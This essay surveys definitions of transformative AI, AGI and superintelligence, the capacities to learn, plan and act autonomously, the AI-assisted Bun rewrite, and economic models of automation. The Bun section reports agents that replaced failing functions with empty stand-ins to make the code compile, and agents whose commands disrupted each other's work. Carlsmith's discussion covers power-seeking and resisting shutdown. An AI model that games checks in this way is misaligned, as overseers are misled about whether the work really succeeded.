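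A general system can also exist but have little effect, for example because it is banned or too expensive. A ban doesn't disqualify a system under Cotra's definition of transformative AI, but a high price can. Her definition assumes wide use only where it is profitable, so it wouldn't count work that costs $500 with the system and $50 with a person. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition would probably include the banned system too. Karnofsky's rough definition excludes both systems unless they cause a transition in some other way.

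A system that is withheld from sale could still transform the economy. A company might use it for its own research, and the resulting inventions could have that effect without any customer using the system directly. An expensive system might also matter if its owners reserved it for a few extremely valuable problems. A high price would probably be a temporary obstacle, but a ban could last as long as governments could enforce it.

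Suppose a general system goes on sale in 2030 and comes into wide use, but takes until 2080 to transform the economy. Someone who forecasts AGI for 2030 and someone who forecasts transformative AI for 2080 may expect the same events. Muehlhauser might date the transformation much closer to 2030 if the later effects were more or less inevitable by then.

A long delay is plausible even with very capable AI. In another chapter of the NBER volume, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue that firms would at first underuse a sudden supply of machine "geniuses". Companies design most of their workflows so that nobody has to solve an unusual problem, and managers would need time to redesign those workflows. METR similarly expects the effect of AGI on jobs and wages to depend on how quickly firms adopt it and on regulatory barriers to automation.

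The choice between these terms may make little difference to a forecast if AI improves itself rapidly. In an intelligence explosion, each generation of machines designs a more capable one, and AISafety.info notes that superintelligence might then arrive shortly after AGI or transformative AI. But whether the transition will be fast is one of the main things people disagree about, and separate terms let them state that disagreement.

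### Which term suits which question

AGI is a good term for asking what AI companies are trying to build, because several of them have said it is their goal. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* argues that using the word helps the public scrutinise that goal, even if the companies turn out to be wrong about reaching it. It also warns that people may always think of "real AGI" as just around the corner. High-level machine intelligence, in its strict sense, is better for questions about wages and employment, because an employer deciding whether to replace a worker compares prices as well as performance.

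The concept of superintelligence is most useful for asking whether people could keep control of machines much more capable than they are. The concept of transformative AI suits questions about the size of the change AI would bring, such as how much a funder should spend on preparing for it or which historical events are fair comparisons.

None of these terms works very well in law. Regulators need to know before release whether a rule covers a system, and the review suggests that terms for critical capabilities may be the most promising basis for such rules. For example, a developer can test whether a model helps people make biological weapons without deciding whether it is generally intelligent. Joe Carlsmith's definition of risky AI, which combines advanced abilities with planning and strategic awareness, takes a similar approach. However, nobody can list every dangerous capability in advance.

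A badly chosen legal term can defeat the purpose of a rule. The review's example is the Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s, which banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit. A law that applied only to AGI could miss the surveillance programs in the same way.

### "Super Intelligence" as an official name

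On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling US federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". Croxton (2026) had pointed out a few days earlier, in *'Super Intelligence'*, that the president's new name for AI was already a technical term. The order applies it to a far larger class of systems than the technical term does. According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever the existing statute calls artificial intelligence. That covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans, which appears to include an ordinary spam filter.

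The order also justifies the new name by citing the "transformative capabilities of these technologies". It therefore applies a term for machines far beyond human ability to all AI, and explains the choice with the word "transformative", which safety researchers reserve for changes on the scale of the industrial revolution.

The executive order has little immediate legal effect. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording, and that the order does not change the range of technologies that federal law covers. The firm warns that federal terms could diverge from those in state laws and international standards. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft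 a legal definition, so a larger change may follow.

Usage has been inconsistent so far. Giella found a State Department page that calls a programme the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then refers to "AI" four times. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". A reader who finds "Super Intelligence" in a federal report can't tell from the name alone whether the term refers to a frontier model or routine office software.

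Opponents of advanced AI have stretched the word "superintelligence" too, though less far. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reported on their campaign six days before Trump signed the order. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) defines artificial superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. This definition does not require AI to exceed humans, and it is almost the same as one of the definitions of AGI in the literature review. The bill would also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. That condition concerns a dangerous capability, so it could apply to a system that was neither generally intelligent nor superintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

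A ban on "superintelligence" could therefore cover nearly all AI under the order's definition, AGI under the bill's, or only machines far beyond human ability under Bostrom's. Representative Ted Lieu of California expects Congress to stay closer to Bostrom's older meaning. Giella quotes him predicting that Congress will use "SI" only for a frontier language model that has reached, or nearly reached, "the high bar of super intelligence".

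## The capacities to learn, plan and act autonomously

An AI system that did all of a scientist's work unaided would have to find things out, decide what to do next and carry the work through. Safety researchers usually call these abilities learning, planning and autonomous action. Current AI systems have each of them to some degree. It is less clear how much of each a transformation on Karnofsky's scale would require, or whether any single system would need all three.

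### Learning

"Learning" can mean at least three things when people apply it to AI:

- During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the connections in a model, as it did for AlphaZero. The results are permanent.
- Within a task, a model can make use of whatever it has just read or tried, such as a user's documents or an error message. Its connections stay the same, and the information is lost afterwards unless someone saves it.
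- During use, a system could in principle change lastingly through its own experience, as an employee does who is better at the job after a year than after a week.

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that AI models learn "essentially nothing" after deployment. When circumstances change, human experts collect new data and build a new version. The experts also define success and choose the order of the training stages, largely by trial and error. In effect, people do much of the learning for the model, which causes problems when it has to handle cases unlike its training data. Dupoux and colleagues argue that a larger training set can't solve this problem, because real life keeps changing and always contains new cases.

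Their remedy combines two ways of learning that AI researchers have mostly studied separately. In learning from observation, a system tries to predict a missing part of its data, such as the next word, and adjusts its connections to do better. This works well with huge datasets, but it gives the system no way to decide which data to look for next, and it makes causes hard to distinguish from correlations. In learning from action, a system tries things and adjusts to the results. It looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

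*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + *γ*³*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₀ is the reward at the start, *r*₁ the reward one step later and so on, and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This method can discover solutions that nobody had thought of, but it needs a clear measure of success and usually a very large number of attempts.

A toddler with a new toy may play with it at random, copy another child or follow an adult's instructions. Dupoux and colleagues propose a controller that would let a machine similarly switch between ways of learning and choose its own data. A slower outer process, modelled on evolution, would tune the controller and the starting state of the rest of the system. They offer this as a roadmap, not a working system.

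The claim that deployed models learn nothing seems fair if it refers to a model's weights, but it understates what a model can learn within a task. A coding agent that reads an unfamiliar program, runs it and corrects its own mistakes has learned something useful, even if it retains this only until the task ends. Developers can preserve what the agent learned by having it write notes for later agents. Notes can store facts and rules, but they are probably a poor substitute for the skill that comes from long practice.

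Dupoux and colleagues think AI needs a different architecture, but a year earlier the physicist Aguirre (2025) thought most of the remaining work was engineering. He wrote in *Keep the Future Human* that continual learning already existed at some level in AI systems and that known techniques would probably improve it. He also guessed how various abilities would reach human level. For planning, he gave an 85% chance that combining existing methods with known techniques would be enough and a 5% chance that new techniques would be needed. For models of the world, he put the chance of needing new techniques at 30%.

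Lasting learning can also happen outside the individual machine. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, used self-driving vehicles to illustrate the value of pooling experience, since a central training process can learn from a whole fleet. A model that never changes in use can therefore be part of a larger system that learns, as long as people or another AI retrain it. For routine office work, a new version every few months might be enough. Relying on periodic retraining is harder in scientific research, because each discovery changes what is worth trying next.

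### Planning

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines agentic planning as making and executing plans to pursue objectives, based on models of the world. A world model here is whatever a system uses to predict the results of an action. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses chess to explain that planning can be explicit or implicit. A program plans explicitly if it searches through possible moves and replies before choosing. A trained neural network may plan implicitly, proposing a good move at once because training has shaped it to favour moves that work out well. Under Carlsmith's definition, a system counts as a planner, whatever method it uses, if treating it as one predicts its behaviour well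 enough.

Programmers can easily supply the world model for a board game. The rules of Go fit on about one page of code, so a program can play against itself as many times as its computing budget allows. MuZero, a later system from Google DeepMind, learned its own model of chess, Go and several video games. Nobody can write down the rules of a laboratory or a labour market like this, so a system must learn them, and any errors in its model carry over into its plans. Bengio and colleagues note that methods based on explicit world models have generally been less successful when the system had to learn the model.

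In Carlsmith's sense, a language model that writes a business plan is an agentic planner only if it chooses its words to bring about some outcome. It may instead write an excellent plan because such a document is a likely continuation of the user's request.

A long project also has to be divided into steps, and the chance of a mistake grows with the number of steps. Aguirre points out that a task with 20 steps, all of which must go right, needs about 97% reliability at each step to succeed half the time. At 97% reliability per step, a task with 200 steps would succeed about once in 440 attempts.

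This calculation changes if the system can recover from errors. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 3% to 0.3% a step, and the task with 200 steps now succeeds about 55% of the time. Noticing and fixing mistakes can therefore help as much as making a tenth as many. But the system needs some way to tell that a step has failed, which is much easier in programming than in, say, diplomacy.

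### Acting with little supervision

An AI agent works in a loop. It observes its surroundings, chooses an action, carries it out and observes the result. For a coding agent, an observation might be the contents of a file and an action might be an edit or a test run. Developers can turn a language model into an agent by giving it tools and adding scaffolding, which is ordinary software that passes the model's output to the tools and returns the results to the model.

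Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others, and affordances are the actions available to a system. In their example, a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances, because they cannot act on the world. An agent with internet access has many affordances even without a body. The head of an organisation, for example, could now do the whole job remotely.

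Supervision also comes in degrees. A person can approve every action, approve only the risky ones, watch and step in when something goes wrong, or look only at the finished work. Drexler distinguishes between participating in AI research, guiding it and monitoring it, and argues that people could guide and monitor the work without taking part in its central loop. If that is right, people could oversee a fast automated process without slowing it to human speed.

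People also choose how closely to supervise a system, so the level of supervision doesn't directly measure what the system could do alone. A bank might insist on approving every payment an agent makes even if the agent never gets one wrong. In early 2025, Aguirre thought that most general AI worked as an assistant partly by design, but largely because it was not yet competent enough for complex actions.

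### What makes an environment complex

Acting autonomously is much easier in some settings than in others. In chess, both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and there is only one opponent. Running a company is harder in at least four ways.

Managers have only partial information about their customers and rivals. They deal with other agents, who respond to the company's actions and may try to mislead it. They meet situations that nobody has faced before. The results of a decision may take years to appear, and by then many other things have changed.

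Long delays are a particular problem for learning from action. With *γ* at 0.99 in the sum above, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away for about 0.004%. A higher *γ* gives distant rewards more weight, but the system still has to work out which of a thousand earlier actions led to the reward.

Physical work involves a much larger set of possible actions. Dupoux and colleagues put the number of independent movements in robotics or animation at roughly 200 to 300, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially as movements are added. A robot can't try them all, and some failed attempts will cause damage. Carlsmith thinks agentic planning is especially useful in settings like these, which are new, complex and offer few chances for trial and error.

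### Two ways of combining the capacities

Carlsmith wanted to describe AI that would be worth worrying about if it sought power. Karnofsky's term describes a result, so Carlsmith defined the systems themselves by three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
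- Agentic planning, as defined above.
- Strategic awareness: the models it uses in planning represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real world.

A strategically aware system could predict, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. It would also have to use that knowledge in its plans. Carlsmith deliberately set the capability threshold below AGI, so some systems with all three properties might not be very dangerous.

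Aguirre's definition of AGI combines autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He suggests reading "AGI" as "autonomous general intelligence" and thinks only humans currently combine all three at a high level. His definition differs from Carlsmith's mainly in requiring generality. A system that was very good at hacking, planned its attacks and understood its own situation could meet Carlsmith's definition even if it was very bad at medicine or law, but Aguirre would not call it AGI.

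The table applies both schemes to three machines. The entries for the coding agent are judgements based largely on the Bun project, described below.

| Property | Thermostat | Chess engine such as AlphaZero | Coding agent of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced capability (Carlsmith) | No | No, since chess gives little power | Arguably, in some software engineering |
| Agentic planning (Carlsmith) | No | Yes | Probably |
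| Strategic awareness (Carlsmith) | No | No | Unclear |
| Autonomy (Aguirre) | High, for one simple job | High, within a game | High for hours, on a well-defined job |
| Generality (Aguirre) | None | Very low | High |
| Intelligence (Aguirre) | Almost none | Superhuman at chess | Expert level in much of programming |

Autonomy alone is not impressive. A thermostat observes and acts without help, but it has no model of the effects of its actions. A chess engine does plan, but it models only the game.

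Strategic awareness is hard to judge in a coding agent. Its underlying model was trained on a vast amount of text about computers, companies and AI, and Carlsmith thought training on internet text would make it hard to keep a system ignorant of its situation. But an agent that can answer questions about power doesn't necessarily use those answers when it plans how to fix a bug.

Generality is also hard to score. Aguirre's table of examples lists chess programs as narrow AI but MuZero as general-purpose AI, apparently because MuZero can master several games. By that standard, a system could count as general long before it could do most office jobs.

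### What the agents did in the Bun port

Bun is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in the programming language Zig, and it repeatedly crashed and leaked memory. The language Rust catches many of the mistakes that cause such problems before a program can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used AI agents to translate 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. He had an interest in the project's success, because Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025 and he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5.

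Sumner began by talking with Claude for about three hours, and Claude wrote up the result as a guide to translating each pattern in the old code. Agents then went through the program to work out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, and wrote their conclusions in another file. Other agents checked both documents for mistakes, and Sumner read both himself. A trial on three of the 1,448 files followed.

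The full run used about 64 agents at its peak. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two reviewed it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, although none of the code worked yet.

Getting the new version to work took most of the remaining time. Agents sorted about 16,000 compiler errors by component and fixed them in parallel. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that they did this from midnight until 11.30 in the morning, partly while Sumner's team slept. The agents then ran Bun's existing tests, traced each failure and tried again. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Eventually every test passed on all six combinations of operating system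 and processor, and Sumner merged the new version, which added just over a million lines.

The agents also made mistakes that a sensible team of engineers would soon have stopped making. Two minutes into the full run, some of them used commands that interfered with one another's unsaved work. Later, when told to get the code to compile, agents replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner dealt with both problems by changing the instructions. He forbade the disruptive commands in the workflow and told reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

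These corrections fit the argument of Dupoux and colleagues rather well. The agents could correct a line of code after a failed test, but when the whole process went wrong, a person noticed and changed the rules. The new rules worked within hours and applied to every agent, which is much faster than retraining a model or a workforce.

Besides making corrections, Sumner chose the goal and the new language, and decided to translate everything at once while keeping the old structure. He monitored the agents' output for most of the 11 days, compared much of the old and new code by eye, and checked that the tests were really running. Most importantly, he had tests that worked equally well for the Zig and Rust versions, because the Bun team had written them in a third language. On one system, they made nearly 1.4 million separate checks.

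In the previous section's terms, the environment was enormous but not especially complex, because the agents could see all the code, could check the old program for most of what the new one should do, and usually got feedback quickly. Gergely concludes that repeating the feat would take an expert who knows the program well, an extremely thorough set of tests and a willingness to spend heavily. At Anthropic's public prices, the port would have cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

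Kelley (2026), the head of the Zig project, objected in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that if the tests had missed so many bugs in the old code, they could hardly guarantee a million lines of new code that people had not reviewed. This is a good point about the tests, which missed all 19 known regressions (things that used to work and then didn't) that the port introduced. In one, an agent put in a temporary number that was meant to be replaced in a later phase of the project but never was. This lowered the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects reached the new limit.

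Besides the tests, Rust's compiler also acted as a safeguard. It rules out some kinds of memory error in all but the roughly 4% of the code that Sumner's team has marked as exempt. By July the team had fixed all 19 regressions, and the new version had removed 128 bugs found in the old one. The new version was also in heavy use, and the programmer Willison (2026) confirmed that Anthropic was shipping it inside Claude Code, its coding agent, by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy. The port succeeded as engineering, though it needed repairs afterwards.

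### Whether the work needs agents at all

The case against needing agents starts from the fact that people usually want AI to perform a task. Drexler calls a system that does this a service. As Sotala (2020) summarizes the idea, a service produces bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A superhuman translation system would qualify, even though it would need to know a great deal about history, science and engineering.

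Research and development is a collection of tasks, so AI services could automate it piece by piece, including the development of new AI services. Drexler (2019) argued in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, presented at a workshop that January, that the ability to produce a new service whenever someone needs one would amount to general intelligence, even if no single machine resembled a general mind. Agents would be one class of product among many. Drexler also saw little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI, and thought human oversight of design work adds value because people need to say what they want.

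Bengio and colleagues propose a different way to do without agents. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals of its own. One part would generate theories to account for the data. Another would estimate how likely an answer is, given a question, by averaging over the theories:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

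A theory gets more weight the better it fits the data and the simpler it is. In the usual version of this approach, each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its initial weight, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight. Averaging the theories' predictions by weight guards against overconfidence. Suppose two theories are equally well supported, and one gives a proposed action a 90% chance of causing harm while the other gives it none. The system would report a 45% chance of harm, whereas an ordinary model might use only the theory that predicts no harm.

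Such a system could suggest experiments to human scientists or screen the actions of AI agents and block dangerous ones. However, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the system would be easy to turn into an agent. A user could ask it how to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, feed back the result and ask again. They also had not yet shown that their methods would scale, since researchers had applied them only to short theories in particular fields.

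Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect agents anyway. The strongest, in his view, is that agentic planning is useful. Selling a product, running an experiment and winning a war all involve choosing actions for their results, and AI that can't do this would leave much of the work to people. He also thinks agents may be the most efficient systems to build. Many tasks have little training data, so training one broad system that picks up new tasks quickly may be easier than building a separate system for each. Finally, planning might arise without anyone intending it. For example, a system trained hard enough to predict text might come to make plans internally because planning helps it predict.

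Carlsmith was cautious about this. He thought predictions of the form "people do this task by planning, so machines will have to plan too" had a poor record. Many valuable tasks, such as translation and protein classification, don't seem to need an agent. The suggestion that planning might arise by accident is the most speculative of his reasons, partly because developers might be unable to tell whether it had happened.

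Part of the dispute comes from not specifying whether "agent" refers to a component or to the whole system. Carlsmith gives an example in which several AI systems together do a chief executive's strategic planning. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, another predicts whether a panel of people would consider them legal and ethical, and another divides the chosen plan into tasks. The combined system pursues the company's success, although none of its components does. A sufficiently complete set of Drexler's services could therefore be an agent under Carlsmith's definition.

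The division into parts still matters because people can inspect what passes between them or do some of the steps themselves. The Bun port had much of this structure, with separate agents for writing and reviewing and a person in charge, but Claude filled nearly every role. Nobody had to build a specialised Zig-to-Rust translator, which supports Carlsmith's point about the efficiency of broad systems. The port also supports his prediction that slower humans would slow down automated work, since no one could have approved 1,300 lines a minute.

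### Which of Karnofsky's conditions need agents

The condition about scientists does require an agent, at least at the level of the whole system, because the system must keep a research project going for years without human help. Its parts could still be bounded services. A Scientist AI that only answered people's questions would not meet the condition, however good its answers, but it could help human scientists bring about a transition that fits Karnofsky's rough definition. The condition probably also requires some form of lasting learning, because a research project must build on its own discoveries. Notes and automatic retraining might be enough.

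Most jobs in 2016 involved taking action as well as answering questions, so meeting the condition about jobs also requires autonomous action. Much of that action could be narrow. A machine that picks fruit or drives a lorry must observe, decide and act, but it doesn't need strategic awareness or long-term plans. Many limited agents together might therefore replace most jobs by number. Counting by wages instead gives more weight to managers and professionals, whose work depends more on long-term planning and dealing with other people.

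The remaining condition, that AI is itself the main driver of the transition, can be met without agents. Surveillance software would not have to act on its own, because officials could do the planning and acting themselves, though autonomous weapons would, at least within a battle.

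## How transformative AI differs from narrower automation

A transformation on Karnofsky's scale would mostly come from machines doing work that people do now, unless surveillance or weapons drove it. In narrower automation, machines take over some tasks and people are still needed for the rest, as has happened for more than two centuries. Economists use a task-based model to work out what changes when machines go from doing some tasks to doing most or all of them.

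### Tasks, costs and bottlenecks

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out a recent version of the model. The Anthropic Institute published it in September 2026. The institute's parent, the AI company Anthropic, has a commercial interest in how people see AI's economic effects. But the core of the model is standard, and readers can replace the inputs with their own in an online tool.

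In this model, a task is a type of work, such as reviewing contracts, and each review is one instance. Firms give each instance to a worker or to capital, which includes computers running AI, depending on which costs less. If a lawyer earns $100 an hour and reviews two contracts in that time, each review costs $50. Software that does the same job for less than $50 will replace the lawyer. AI can also help the lawyer, who still does the work, review contracts faster, which economists call augmentation.

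The elasticity of substitution, *s*, measures how easily an economy can make up for less of one task with more of another. At *s* = 0, tasks must come in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which means that if a task becomes 10% more expensive relative to the others, firms cut their relative use of it by only about 5% and so spend a larger share of their money on it. Whenever *s* is below 1, tasks complement one another and the scarcest become bottlenecks. For example, a builder who can't find an electrician gains little from an unlimited supply of contract reviews. If *s* were 1 or more, making even one task free and unlimited would make output infinite.

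Since nothing like that has happened, *s* is probably below 1 for the economy as a whole. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 0.3 and support a low value with the history of computers. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, but computers' share of income in US private business has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen. The Gradient describes a similar pattern, the Baumol effect. Televisions and food became cheap, but they can't replace healthcare and education, which still need a lot of labour and so take up a growing share of income. However, published estimates of *s* fall on both sides of 1, and all of them come from technologies much narrower than transformative AI.

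### The ceiling on output

Suppose people do every task at first and all tasks matter equally. Machines then start doing a share *f* of the tasks at no cost and in unlimited quantities. Output rises for two reasons. The free tasks no longer hold back the others, which multiplies output by 1/(1 − *f*) to the power *s*/(1 − *s*). The displaced workers also move to the remaining tasks, so each of those gets 1/(1 − *f*) times as much labour, and output rises in the same proportion. Multiplying the two effects gives the ceiling:

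highest possible output ÷ original output = (1/(1 − *f*))^(1/(1 − *s*))

With *s* at 0.5 and half of all tasks free, each effect doubles output, so output rises fourfold.

| Share of tasks that become free | Ceiling if *s* = 0 | Ceiling if *s* = 0.3 | Ceiling if *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times |
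| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | None | None | None |

These are limits on the level of output, however long it takes to reach them. Real gains would usually be smaller, because AI costs money to run and displaced workers may be less productive in their new jobs. The formula also leaves out the buildings, machines and materials that the remaining workers would need. On the other hand, it assumes that people never get better at the tasks they keep. If they did, output could eventually exceed these limits.

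The effect of automation on output depends heavily on how easily workers can move to other tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI did all cognitive tasks, which they take to be a third of GDP, with infinite productivity while everyone else carried on as before, output would rise by only 18% with *s* at 0.3, or 50% with *s* at 0.5. Doing the same for software alone, about 2% of GDP, would add at most 2% under either value. But if the displaced cognitive workers doubled the workforce on the other human tasks, which account for another third of GDP, output would double with *s* at 0.5.

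### Why breadth matters more than brilliance

Automating 20% of tasks can multiply output by at most 1.6, however good the AI is, because the formula already assumes perfect AI. The model also covers less capable AI. If AI makes workers *k* times faster at a share *f* of tasks and they can move freely between tasks, output is multiplied by (1 − *f* + *f*/√*k*)^(−2) when *s* is 0.5.

| Share of tasks affected | How much faster | Output, starting from 1 |
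|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 times | 1.34 |
| 20% | 1,000,000 times | 1.56 |
| 50% | 10 times | 2.31 |
| 80% | 2 times | 1.71 |

An AI that doubled people's speed at four-fifths of their tasks would raise output more than one that was a million times faster than people at a fifth of them. Once AI has made a task much faster, nearly all the remaining time is spent on the tasks it can't help with.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, found the same pattern within research. With bottlenecks equivalent to *s* = 0.5, infinitely capable AI that did a quarter of the research tasks people now do could speed up progress at most fourfold. If it did 90% of them, the limit would be 225 times. A tenfold acceleration would require AI to take over about half. In economics, Jones's own field, a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take an economist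 a lifetime by hand, but the field has not advanced at anything like that pace.

Harm may require much less breadth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones points out that the benefits of AI have to wait until most weak links are gone, but breaking a single link can do great damage (Jones, 2026). For example, someone could use an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering to hack the financial system. The argument for breadth therefore applies to economic growth, and it gives little reassurance about narrow systems that are good at attacking things.

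### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues used their model to simulate the US economy until the start of 2030. They describe the results as illustrations and do not assign them probabilities. Each scenario starts from their estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of the economy's work and was performing about a tenth of that.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
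| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work in which people or firms use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker outright | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 that AI takes over | 50 | 25 | 0 |
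| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Multiplying four numbers gives roughly the effect on total factor productivity. In the substantial scenario, they are labour's 60% share of income, the 30% of work that AI can affect, 40% use, and a gain of 0.45 (the logarithm of 1.57). Their product is about 3.2%, which is close to the exact solution of the equations. GDP rises by more than productivity because firms also invest more. In the extreme scenario, firms end up with 56% more capital than they would have without AI.

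The extreme scenario meets one of the numerical thresholds for transformative AI but not another. Productivity grows by 7.3% in the final year, about seven times the 1% growth without AI and well above the three- to fivefold increase in the definition by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. But GDP growth of 15.4% is about half of Cotra's threshold. The substantial scenario, with productivity growth of 2.3%, meets neither threshold.

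One of the model's assumptions probably makes these gains too small. Korinek and colleagues treat a contract review by AI and one by a lawyer as different products, with the same elasticity of 0.5 as two unrelated tasks. An extra AI review therefore makes up for a missing human review no better than an unrelated service would. That may be fair while clients insist on a lawyer's signature, but it seems much too pessimistic once AI does the job equally well. In modeling research, they also leave out some of the feedback by which AI could speed up its own development, and they describe the resulting effects as likely a lower bound.

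They also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. Respondents predicted when AI would match a skilled professional at eight cognitive tasks, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a new kind of job. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40% of what it could do. On the hardest task, making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, 39% expected AI to succeed by 2030 and 40% thought it never would.

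Korinek and colleagues ran each person's answers through the model. The median result was GDP 8.6% above the path without AI, almost the same as in the substantial scenario, and half of the results fell between 3% and 19%. These results are what people's views of AI imply if the model is right, since nobody was asked to predict GDP. Only 3,259 respondents answered all five questions. The simulations also took every other setting from the substantial scenario, which may have pulled the results towards it.

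### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so much lower

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity only a little over a decade, adding less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, or about 1% in total at most, as Jones and Tonetti report. Korinek and colleagues say their modest scenario is only slightly above his figure.

Acemoglu reaches his low figure by essentially the same multiplication as above, adding up the cost savings on each task weighted by the task's share of spending. The scenarios differ mainly in how much work AI does. From the modest scenario to the extreme one, the product rises about twentyfold. The share of all work done with AI rises from 4% to 30%, which accounts for a factor of 7.5, and the larger gain on each task accounts for the other factor of 2.7. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel accepted Acemoglu's approach but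 questioned some of his empirical choices, and arrived at a quite different answer of 0.7 points a year.

So Acemoglu's estimate is a reasonable guide to what would happen if AI reached only a small part of the economy's work. It is much weaker evidence that AI will stay within that part, because the share of work is an input to his calculation.

A separate dispute concerns how much bottlenecks limit economic growth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to this question. In the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor objects that Charles Jones works with a fixed set of tasks and underestimates how general AI will be. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

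The objection about fixed tasks has some merit. Jones and Tonetti allow for new methods, but they treat each one as a better way of doing an old task, as when farmers went from tilling by hand to ploughing with an ox and then a tractor. Sometimes firms eliminate the task instead. Supermarkets, for example, eliminated the task of fetching goods from behind the counter by letting customers take them from the shelves. If AI helps firms redesign their work around whatever is hard to automate, the bottlenecks will be weaker than estimates based on the past suggest. It is hard to say how much weaker, and Bayesian Investor's 30% depends at least as much on automation arriving early as on this effect.

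### Wages and labour's share of income

When a machine takes over a task, everything that firms used to pay people for that task goes to the machine's owner, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper. This lowers labour's share of income. Bottlenecks raise it, because the tasks left to people become scarcer relative to everything else and firms pay more for them. Wages therefore depend on both how much cheaper the machines are and how much work they take over.

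In the extreme scenario, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, and nearly 18% of these workers are unemployed. Wages in all other occupations, such as electrical work and care work, are 34% higher because AI has made everything else more plentiful. The two effects almost cancel out, leaving labour's total income nearly the same as it would have been without AI. Labour receives 45% of an economy that is 1.32 times as large, which equals about 60% of the economy without AI. Nearly the whole gain goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would be enough to compensate cognitive workers, but no country has ever made a transfer of that size in response to new technology.

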